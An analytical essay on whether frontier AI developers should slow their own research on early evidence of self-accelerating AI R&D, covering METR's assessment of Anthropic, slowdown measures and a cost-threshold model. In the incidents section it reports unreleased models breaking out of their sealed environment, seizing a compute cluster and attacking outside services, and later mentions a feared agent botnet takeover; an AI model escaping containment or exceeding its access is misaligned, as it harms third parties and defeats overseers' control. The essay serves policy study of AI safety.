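# Should AI developers slow their own research at the first signs of self-accelerating progress?

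## What is an internal slowdown, and what would it respond to?

An internal slowdown is an AI company's decision to delay, limit or halt its own research, model training or model use. The companies in question are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train models at or near the highest existing level of capability. They increasingly use those models to do AI research and engineering (AI research automation), and some of their executives worry that this could make progress too fast for people to control. In the autumn of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their work. People disagree about whether companies should slow down sooner, and on what evidence.

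### From pretraining to release

A developer starts with pretraining, which adjusts the numbers inside a neural network (its weights) until the network is good at predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is an unreliable assistant. The developer then makes it more useful through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to high scores. Each task comes in an "environment", a simulated workspace with a scoring rule. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, known as checkpoints, and evaluates them by measuring what the model can do and looking for dangerous behaviour. Next comes internal deployment, when the company's own engineers and researchers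 start working with the model, and then release to customers. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, put the gap between internal use and release at weeks to months.

These stages overlap, and researchers also run smaller experiments throughout to help decide what to put into the next big training run. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) divides the sources of progress into more computing power and better "software", which includes network design, training methods, data and the tools around a finished model. AI models mostly help with the software.

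AI models already help at nearly every stage of AI development. The best general account is *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with researchers from AI companies. Developers use language models to filter pretraining data, grade answers during reinforcement learning and assist in safety training. One company employee had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have built himself. The largest gains were in coding. A successful researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks a model did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Other tasks may not show the same gain, and the report also cites a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

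Toner and colleagues describe the work of AI research as a ladder with four rungs: engineering at the bottom, then running experiments, then coming up with ideas, and finally strategy, which means choosing which direction to pursue and what to drop. They knew of no benchmarks for the upper two rungs, so a company could automate a great deal before anyone had a good measure of how much was left. Automation of the lower rungs has advanced quickly. When METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, tested an earlier generation of models on its research engineering tasks, the best of them outscored human experts when both had two hours. The experts were ahead with eight hours, and with 32 they scored about twice as high as the best model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control*. Fist and Khan describe a more open-ended Anthropic project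 on an unsolved problem in AI safety, in which models with five to seven days achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers given similar time. The project covered only one problem and two people, but it is some evidence that the human advantage on longer work has shrunk.

### Recursive self-improvement as a spectrum

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI models help build better models, which help build still better ones. People use the term for very different amounts of help. At one end, a programmer accepts a model's suggestions for a few lines of code. Further along, models write most of the code and run the experiments while people choose the questions. At the far end, a model designs and trains its successor without human involvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, uses the term only for this last case. It says that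 the company had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable.

*Iron Makes Iron*, an essay in Hyperdimensional by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, divides the spectrum of recursion into weak and strong. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron tools to make iron. This is common in the history of technology. In strong recursion, the technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself, which has never happened as far as anyone knows. The essay accepts METR's finding that Anthropic was, by October 2026, improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but questions who specified the tasks. People probably did, which would make this weak recursion. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, takes a similar view of Anthropic's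 report that its model, Claude, writes over 80% of the company's merged code. Interviewed for Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, he sees this as a sign that the tool is helpful, not of a great leap.

The distinction is useful, but it concerns who is in charge rather than how fast research moves. As the Hyperdimensional essay grants, a company whose managers set every goal could still speed up a great deal. A company that handed everything to its models might hardly speed up if it ran short of chips.

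Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on whether better models add research effort faster than further improvements require it. Each improvement takes more effort than the last because the easy discoveries come first. Forethought, a research group, compares how fast AI software improves with how fast research effort has had to grow to sustain the improvement. It estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. Suppose researchers had to double their effort every year to keep that up (an invented figure). Each doubling of effort would then produce two doublings of efficiency. If AI models did the research, each doubling of efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. That is more than the next doubling requires, so each doubling would arrive sooner than the last. If effort instead had to double every three months, each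 doubling of efficiency would require four times the effort but supply only twice as much, and progress would die away.

Forethought concludes from past data that software has probably improved faster than the effort behind it has grown, which favours acceleration. But the estimate measures effort by the number of human researchers, who also had increasing computing power for their experiments. If the extra computing power produced part of the progress, the feedback loop is weaker than the estimate suggests. Forethought sees two main obstacles to acceleration. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and each new generation of AI may take months to train. It thinks more efficient experiments and shorter training runs could get around both. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic has also named chip fabrication, the power grid and the bandwidth between chips as possible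 limits.

A loop can also stall on whatever the models cannot do. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, if coding is half of research work and AI makes it ten times faster, research as a whole goes only about 1.8 times faster. Even instantaneous coding would no more than double the speed of research. Some participants at the Georgetown workshop expected a bottleneck of this sort. Others thought research would keep creating new kinds of work for people, so progress might be very fast with humans still central to it. Toner and colleagues doubted that new data would settle the matter in advance, because each camp can explain away the other's evidence by disagreeing about whether a task AI can't yet do is a lasting barrier or just the next thing to be automated.

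### What a company can slow

A developer that wants to slow down has a range of measures to choose from. In rough order of how much they disrupt:

1. Restrict internal access to one model. Most staff and automated agents stop using that model, while a small group continues to test it and everyone else works with older ones.
2. Impose a waiting period. For a fixed time after training, nobody may use the new model to improve the capabilities of later ones, while safety testing continues and so does research with the previous model.
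3. Move staff and compute to safety work. The capability projects that lose people and chips shrink or stop, while the rest of the company's training and research continues.
4. Hold a reinforcement learning run. That model stops improving through practice on tasks, while the company can go on using existing checkpoints and developing other models.
5. Delay pretraining. The next generation starts late, while work on the current generation and small experiments continue.
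6. Cap research compute. Experiments above a set amount of computing power stop, while research below the ceiling and service to customers continue.
7. Halt automated research altogether. Models stop writing code and running experiments for their successors, while people carry on the research by hand and customers keep their products.

The order is only rough, since a year-long waiting period would disrupt more than holding a reinforcement learning run for a weekend. Companies also combine measures. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a 14-day waiting period and a delay of at least six weeks to the next pretraining run. The company had also pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la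 IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than a hundred to follow.

The waiting period is the least intuitive item on the list because it stops a new model from going straight to work on its successor but lets the rest of the research loop continue. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the developer file a fingerprint of a checkpoint's weights with an auditor and, for a set number of days, use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The developer may keep training the same weights. The proposal doesn't block further training because developers would respond by pulling out fewer checkpoints to test, and unused research ideas would pile up, ready to produce a jump when training resumed. Meanwhile, researchers can use the best model that has already completed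 its wait, which is only slightly behind the new one, as Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.)

People disagree most about the items at the bottom of the list. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants to slow down but calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Diario TI reports that he would prefer a law that blocks models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety to one that caps computing power. Lifland (2026), speaking for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, goes further than the seventh item. He would pause AI research and development, whether done by people or models, as soon as possible and use the time to seek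 an agreement with China.

Delaying a finished model's public release is not an internal slowdown, because the company's own staff can use the model for research in the meantime. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes the same distinction, on the grounds that such delays do not affect the growth of capabilities.

### Incidents and acceleration

Either a safety incident or acceleration evidence might prompt any of these steps. Fist and Khan describe a safety incident in July 2026 in which several instances of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their sealed environment, took over a computing cluster and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Acceleration evidence is data suggesting that progress is speeding up because AI is doing more of the research. Examples include METR's estimate for Anthropic and Anthropic's warning to prospective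 shareholders, quoted in the Hyperdimensional essay, that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration attributable to AI.

Public discussion tends to treat AI incidents and accelerating research as one issue. The introduction to Martin's September 2026 commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, credits incidents and researchers' warnings together with making self-improving AI a public issue. But the July break-out could have happened at a company whose progress was steady, and research could double in speed without any model misbehaving.

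Whether a slowdown responds to an incident or to evidence of acceleration affects what the developer should do and when it can stop. After an incident, the developer can restrict the model or pause the training run, find and repair the fault, test the repair and resume. Evidence of acceleration doesn't point to a fault. Restricting one model achieves little if another of similar ability takes over its research, so the developer needs measures that act on the feedback loop itself, such as a waiting period, a cap on research compute or a halt to automation. With no repair to test, it is also not obvious what would end the slowdown, though safety research might catch up or the evidence might turn out to be wrong.

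The slowdowns of 2026 are hard to classify as responses to either incidents or accelerating research. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work, which is the sort of response an incident calls for. Amodei denied that an incident caused Anthropic's pretraining delay, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as saying the reason was to hold the company "to a higher standard of safety". That is not quite a response to acceleration either, though his waiting period is plainly aimed at self-accelerating progress.

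The two concerns overlap in one way. Fist and Khan argue that serious incidents become more likely if models improve faster than a company's methods for monitoring them. A developer that waits for an incident before responding to acceleration may therefore wait until the models are more capable and the incident is worse.

The central claim is therefore that developers should slow their own research on evidence of acceleration that would be too weak to justify a law. A developer sees this evidence before anyone else, because it consists largely of the company's own experiments, staff records and unreleased models. Toner and colleagues found that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures, and thought an enormous acceleration could happen secretly inside a company. A developer can also restart next month the research it stopped this month, whereas a government that legislates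 on a false alarm restricts a whole industry and may need a second political fight to repeal the law. If so, a mistaken pause does less harm when a company makes it than when a state imposes it.

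## What do developers see before anyone else, and how clear is it?

The most detailed outside account of a developer's private evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published their conclusions on 5 November. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate, so even with internal data they found it hard to tell a modest speed-up from a tripling.

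### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's summary of what it saw. Anthropic shared test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and training efficiency, headcounts, spending on AI agents, counts of merged code and staff surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key employees. The interviews did not cover particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld data that METR would have found relevant.

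The unreleased models matter most for the estimate. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the unreleased models included three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the first in July, the second in August or September and the third in September or October. When METR included their scores, it calculated that Anthropic's benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

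METR was confident that the current acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power Anthropic used for training. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR guessed about 80% of it came from the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that number. Staff told METR that AI mostly sped up research by assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions so far. METR saw no major shortage of data, chips or new ideas that would stop progress within 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

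The public can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a good one, because publishing ways to accelerate research would make the problem worse. But the redactions mean that readers must rely on METR's judgement more than METR itself thinks is ideal.

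There are some reasons to trust that judgement. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, although they give it free usage and access to models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's team also had not expected substantial acceleration, thezvi notes, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. However, METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have ended the argument.

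McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

### What "twice the rate" means

METR's figure of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online guide, describes the method, which uses item response theory, a statistical technique for comparing test-takers who have not all taken the same tests. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so a model scores higher by succeeding where most others fail. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

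Anthropic looks for acceleration by plotting the scores against time, fitting two straight lines that meet at a chosen date, and dividing the slope of the later line by the slope of the earlier one. A ratio of 1 would mean the slope had not changed.

Suppose Anthropic's best model scored 100 in October 2025 and scores had been rising by 12 points a year (both figures are invented). At the old rate, the best model a year later would score 112. At 1.9 times that rate, it would score about 123, which would have taken almost two years at the old rate. This is the sense in which Anthropic made two years of progress in one. It doesn't mean that the new model is twice as capable or does twice as much useful work.

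The company gained 11 points more than it would have on the old trend. If the 80% estimate is right, AI would account for about 9 of those 11 points, on top of whatever it was already contributing before October 2025. That is a large part of the year's 23 points, but people, chips and other causes would still account for more than half of the progress.

A ratio of 1.9 also doesn't show that progress is still accelerating. A company that moved from 12 points a year to 23 and stayed there would have the same ratio, but in a self-reinforcing loop the rate would keep rising. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) extrapolates to superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Two straight lines can't establish whether it does. METR did see signs that some growth rates had risen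 further in recent months, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary. Such evidence bears most directly on whether a loop has started, and outsiders can see very little of it.

### Why the view from outside is different

Anthropic had already published estimates in its system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests when the company releases it. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. According to Infobae, METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

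A few extra models can change the trend a good deal. In the invented example, suppose the best released model scored 115 in July 2026, nine months after the starting point. An outsider would calculate a rate of 20 points a year, about 1.7 times the old one. An insider who also knew of an unreleased model that scored 123 in October would calculate 23 points a year, or 1.9 times. Both calculations are correct, but the outsider's data stop three months earlier.

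The internal models also help distinguish a single jump from a trend. Thezvi concedes that, from the public models alone, you can argue that Anthropic made one large leap with Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at its old pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out. They do make it less likely, but three models that finished training within about four months are few data points for judging a trend.

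Outsiders' measurements are also noisier. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the original index, gave the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 134.3, within a range of about 130 to 139. The June version had scored 130.0, so the range was about twice as wide as the improvement. METR's best-known public measure, the length of programming task that a model can complete, has the same problem. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, published in April by the journalist Lee (2026), pointed out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 hours to 66. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could not tell where its limit lay. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact.

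Models' contribution to research looked much less impressive in one public experiment. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt to improve on a record from March 2026. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, cut the time by about 1% and 1.5% respectively. METR estimated, very roughly, that each 1% had cost human contributors $2,500 in labour.

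That result is compatible with a doubling at Anthropic. The models in the speedrun worked alone on a problem that people had already optimised heavily, whereas Anthropic's staff had newer models and mostly used them as assistants. These differences suggest that an outsider who tests public models working alone will learn little about how fast a company's researchers can work with help from models.

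### What the staff report

Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates than METR did. In informal Slack polls, those with the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because one person's speedup does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for a chip to finish an experiment. Employees might also count work that they would never have bothered to do by hand. In May, METR had raised related objections to a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, criticising the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them (METR, 2026).

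There is also direct evidence that programmers misjudge their own speed. METR found that experienced developers in a randomised trial with tools from early 2025 took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them faster. Tools have improved enormously since then, so the 19% figure is a poor guide to 2026. The gap between what developers believed and what was measured is harder to dismiss. The rise in Anthropic's poll results may be more informative than their level, because a constant bias would cancel out, but nobody knows whether the bias was constant.

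A better trial would be hard to run now. METR began a second one in August 2025 with 57 developers, again randomly assigning each task to be done with or without AI. By February, METR (2026) reported that wider use of AI had made such measurements harder. One possible reason is that the trial needs people who will give up their AI tools for half of their work, and those who gain most from AI have the most reason to refuse.

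Counts of finished work don't depend on self-assessment, but they have to be converted into research progress. Anthropic reported in June that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that if each line of code was as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output (Kwa, 2026). His argument depends heavily on that condition, which may not hold because models can easily produce long-winded code. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

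### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of research work that AI does. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains the scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI "leads," meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while people oversee it. Claude led 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it had not reached full autonomy in any area.

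This is a remarkable change for six months, but it need not speed up research by the same amount. By Amdahl's law, if Claude did 26% of the research instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times faster. The true effect could be smaller, because Claude isn't instant, or larger, because it also helps with most of the rest. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky.

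Some forecasters extrapolate from the index anyway. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that the research will plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining tasks will be automated as quickly as the first quarter were. If Anthropic's researchers gave Claude the easiest tasks first, the later ones will take longer.

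### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI has published data on how well its models do on real research tasks inside the company. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that these data contradict the fastest forecasts. He finds that the length of task the models complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. It also grew far more slowly than in *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI research automates itself within a few years. He says data from Google show a similar pattern. His explanation is that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark, whereas real work is messy.

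Naam's argument is a good reason to distrust the forecasts, but it doesn't contradict METR's finding. He compares OpenAI's progress with what forecasters expected, while METR compares Anthropic's progress with its own past. Progress can fall short of an extreme forecast and still be twice as fast as before. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because, he says, it has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Records of real work may also understate progress, because researchers give better models harder problems, which can keep the measured success rate flat.

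His evidence limits what anyone should infer from the index. METR's claim covers only well-specified tasks, and a company could double its progress on those while improving much less on work that is hard to define.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

The period before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which METR lists among the ways it might have overestimated the acceleration. In the invented example, if Anthropic's normal pace was 15 points a year and it had temporarily slowed to 12, then 23 points a year is only about 1.5 times normal. Anthropic's trend would also steepen if it caught up with rivals by adopting methods they already had, even if the frontier as a whole advanced no faster.

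The choice of tests is a more serious problem. Most benchmarks are graded automatically, as reinforcement learning environments are. A developer that builds more training environments resembling its tests will see its scores rise faster than its models' general ability. This can happen without cheating, because companies naturally train for what they can measure. Keeping most of the benchmarks internal stops outsiders from tuning to them, but not the company that owns them. Such training could explain part of the difference between Anthropic's index and Naam's reading of real work. According to Uncutnews.ch, METR thinks the error might go the other way, because growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

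New methods can accelerate progress without any help from automated research. In April, Epoch AI fitted seven kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability, including one with separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Three of the measures had accelerated, and reasoning models were behind the change. Reasoning models can't fully explain METR's result, because the first of them, OpenAI's o1, came out in December 2024, so much of their effect falls within METR's slower period. But a later improvement in training could have caused another acceleration, and METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025.

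When Mythos first appeared, Todd considered in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether its performance was a fluke, a case of catching up or the result of a one-off increase in computing power. METR's data make a fluke less likely, because later models continued the faster trend, and its findings on training compute count against a one-off increase in computing power. Catching up could still be the explanation, and the choice of tests may have somewhat inflated the measured progress.

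Together, these explanations could plausibly reduce the speed-up from a doubling to METR's lower figure of 1.3. They are less likely to eliminate it, unless the redacted evidence that persuaded METR's initially sceptical staff was badly misleading. A developer deciding whether to slow down would therefore have good evidence that its research had sped up, fair evidence that AI was the main reason, and much weaker evidence that the speed-up would keep growing.

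### How long the evidence took to come out

Anthropic's staff could test each new model before its training had even finished. The public waited for anything from a few weeks to several months:

| Evidence | When Anthropic had it | When the public got it |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code, eight times the earlier amount | Second quarter of 2026 | June |
| Share of research that Claude leads | August | September |
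| Scores of Model 2 | From about July | 5 November |
| Scores of Model 4 | From September or October | 5 November |
| Staff polls of 12 times | October | 5 November |
| The evidence METR found most informative | By 29 October | Mostly redacted |

Even a report published on time can be inaccurate. Anthropic published a risk report in August and gave METR a private version. According to KSL, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This correction became public in November, more than two months after the report.

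These delays matter more when progress is fast. At twice the old rate, a four-month lag hides about eight months of progress at the old pace. At the end of September, a government official relying on Anthropic's system cards would have known of a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. By then, Anthropic's own researchers could have tested Model 2, and perhaps Model 3.

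## Why should a developer act on weaker evidence than a government?

A company that slows its own research has several advantages over a government that slows a whole industry, and the first is that it sees the data earlier. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI knew that its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. It also knew that several teams had stopped holding office hours for colleagues with technical problems, because AI agents now handled much of that work. The public learned this in September, when the company published it and Fortune (2026) reported it.

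A company can also act faster than a government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July that the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that the Trump administration had spent six months on a framework for AI innovation and safety when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it to Congress. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

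A developer can take narrower and cheaper measures than a government, such as keeping one model out of one kind of work while the rest of its business keeps running. A government has to write a rule for every developer, including those whose research hasn't sped up, and public alarm can make that rule much broader than the danger requires. IFP, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, gives the example of a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also stop people from using the computing power for anything else.

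Reversal is easier too. A pause that managers can lift keeps their choices open, which has a value of its own (option value).

Finally, a company that restrains itself coerces nobody else. A government that stops a company's research overrides people who object, so it needs legal authority and reasons that can survive a challenge in court. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous training runs, but only through a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. A company needs no legal proof to stop its own work, but this freedom applies only when it acts alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult and would need government support.

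### The threshold

Earlier data gives a company evidence sooner but doesn't reduce how much it needs. The case for acting on weaker evidence comes from the other differences, as a simple rule shows.

Let *p* be the probability of danger, meaning the probability that serious harm will follow if nobody acts. Let *L* be the size of that loss, *d* the chance that acting averts it, and *c* the cost of acting, which the actor pays whether or not the danger was real. On average, acting saves *p* × *d* × *L*. It is worth the cost when that exceeds *c*, or in other words when

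*p* > *c* / (*d* × *L*)

Acting quickly raises *d*, and keeping measures narrow and easy to reverse lowers *c*. For a government, *c* also includes the harm of coercing companies that turn out to have done nothing dangerous.

Suppose a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm and acting has a 60% chance of averting it (these numbers are all invented). If pausing would do a company 10 units of harm, it should pause when the probability of danger is above 10/600, or about 1.7%. If a government halt would do 200 units of harm, the threshold is 200/600, or about 33%. At any probability between the two, the company should pause but the government should not impose a halt.

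The example assumes that both measures have the same chance of averting the harm, which favors the company. A government halt stops every developer in the country, whereas a company's pause leaves its rivals free to continue. If the pause had only a 0.1 chance of averting the harm, the company's threshold would rise to 10%, and it would reach the government's 33% only if that chance fell to 0.03. Because the pause costs one-twentieth as much as the halt, the company's threshold stays lower as long as the pause is more than one-twentieth as effective.

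The size of the loss matters just as much. If the harm were human extinction and *L* were 100,000, the thresholds would fall to about 0.017% for the company and 0.33% for the government. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems reliably try to do what people want), puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. His figure covers every route to extinction, and no single measure would remove all of that risk. But people with similar beliefs may well think the evidence already justifies a government halt. If so, the argument that companies should act on weaker evidence makes little difference to them.

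The hardest number to estimate is *p*, the probability of danger. To get it from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, you need some view of what faster-improving models could do, how likely they are to do it, and whether the company would notice in time. Even whether progress had sped up was in dispute over the summer. In August, IFP noted that Anthropic's benchmarks showed a new, faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up.

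### What the company stands to lose

A company that thinks only of its own interests will count only its own losses in *L*. If it would bear a tenth of the total loss, or 100, its threshold is 10/60, or about 17%. At a 5% probability of danger, the company ought to pause for everyone's sake but has no selfish reason to.

A company usually bears only a fraction of the harm it causes, because it can't lose more than it is worth. Amodei fears that a badly aligned swarm of AI agents could soon take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most of those computers would belong to people who had no say in how fast the developer worked.

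A developer's losses from a pause also differ from society's, because some of its customers move to a rival, which hurts the developer but mostly not the customers. If these lost sales made up 6 of the developer's 10 units of loss, society would lose only 4, and the threshold for the common good would fall to about 0.7%, while the developer would still use 17%.

Combining a small share of the loss with a small chance of success gives a more discouraging answer:

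| Measure (all figures invented) | Cost *c* | Chance of averting harm *d* | Loss counted *L* | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company pause | 10 | 0.6 | 1,000 | 1.7% |
| Company pause, less effective because rivals continue | 10 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Company pause, counting only the company's own loss | 10 | 0.6 | 100 | 17% |
| Government halt | 200 | 0.6 | 1,000 | 33% |
| Company pause, rivals continue, own loss only | 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 100% |

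In the last row, a company would only break even by pausing, even if it were certain of the danger. The argument therefore shows what a developer ought to do, but gives little reason to expect that the developer will want to do it.

This may be why so many people inside the companies ask someone else to impose restraint. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter describes each company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signers asked the American government to support work on the tools for an international slowdown, but didn't ask their employers to slow down immediately.

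### Judging one's own case

A developer applying the rule must estimate every number in it while making money from the research in question. Lifland expects that government decisions to block models would involve contested judgement calls and many huge problems, but still prefers them to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own activities in the public interest. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, says technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example is OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states.

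A low threshold makes this problem worse. With a threshold of 1.7%, a company should pause if the danger is 3% and continue if it is 1%. Nobody can reliably tell those apart, so an executive who would rather continue can settle on 1% without lying.

But this bias matters mostly when it leads a company to understate the danger, because a company that exaggerates the danger and pauses needlessly mostly harms itself. Bessent's worry that the large labs will capture regulation and stop innovation is about the laws a company asks for, not the pauses it imposes on itself. So the bias is a good reason for a company to decide in advance what would make it stop and to let outsiders check whether that has happened, but not a reason to wait for stronger evidence.

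### False alarms

Anyone who follows the rule will usually pause when there is no danger. At a probability of 1.7%, this is true of about 59 of every 60 pauses. These pauses are still justified under the rule because their total loss is matched by the expected benefit. Sixty pauses with a loss of 10 each add up to 600, and the one pause that meets a real danger saves 600 on average, since it has a 0.6 chance of averting a loss of 1,000.

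After several false alarms, researchers may start looking for ways around the restrictions, and managers may stop reading the warnings. If this halved the chance that a pause worked, from 0.6 to 0.3, the threshold for pausing would double to 3.3%. A company should account for this effect by pausing somewhat less readily than the simple rule suggests.

The public can lose patience too. After METR's report on Anthropic, several forecasters warned that AI might transform the world in 2027. thezvi predicts in *AI #194* that if 2027 passes quietly, some people will declare everyone who took the possibility seriously "discredited" and use this to dismiss AI safety altogether. He thinks forecasters should then lose some credibility, but only about as much as Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016 after he gave Donald Trump a real chance.

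A company can hold back a model for two weeks without announcing that catastrophe is near, and if the delay proves unnecessary, it has lost some staff time and perhaps some sales. A government that halts an industry has to explain why, and if it is wrong, people will be less likely to believe its next warning.

### Governments can start small

The threshold for acting depends mostly on the measure, not on who takes it. Comparing a company's pause with a government's halt overstates the evidence a government needs, because a government can also take small steps. Suppose a duty to report on automated research costs 2 and has a 0.05 chance of averting the harm, because it gives officials time to respond. Its threshold is 2/50, or 4%, far below the 33% for a halt.

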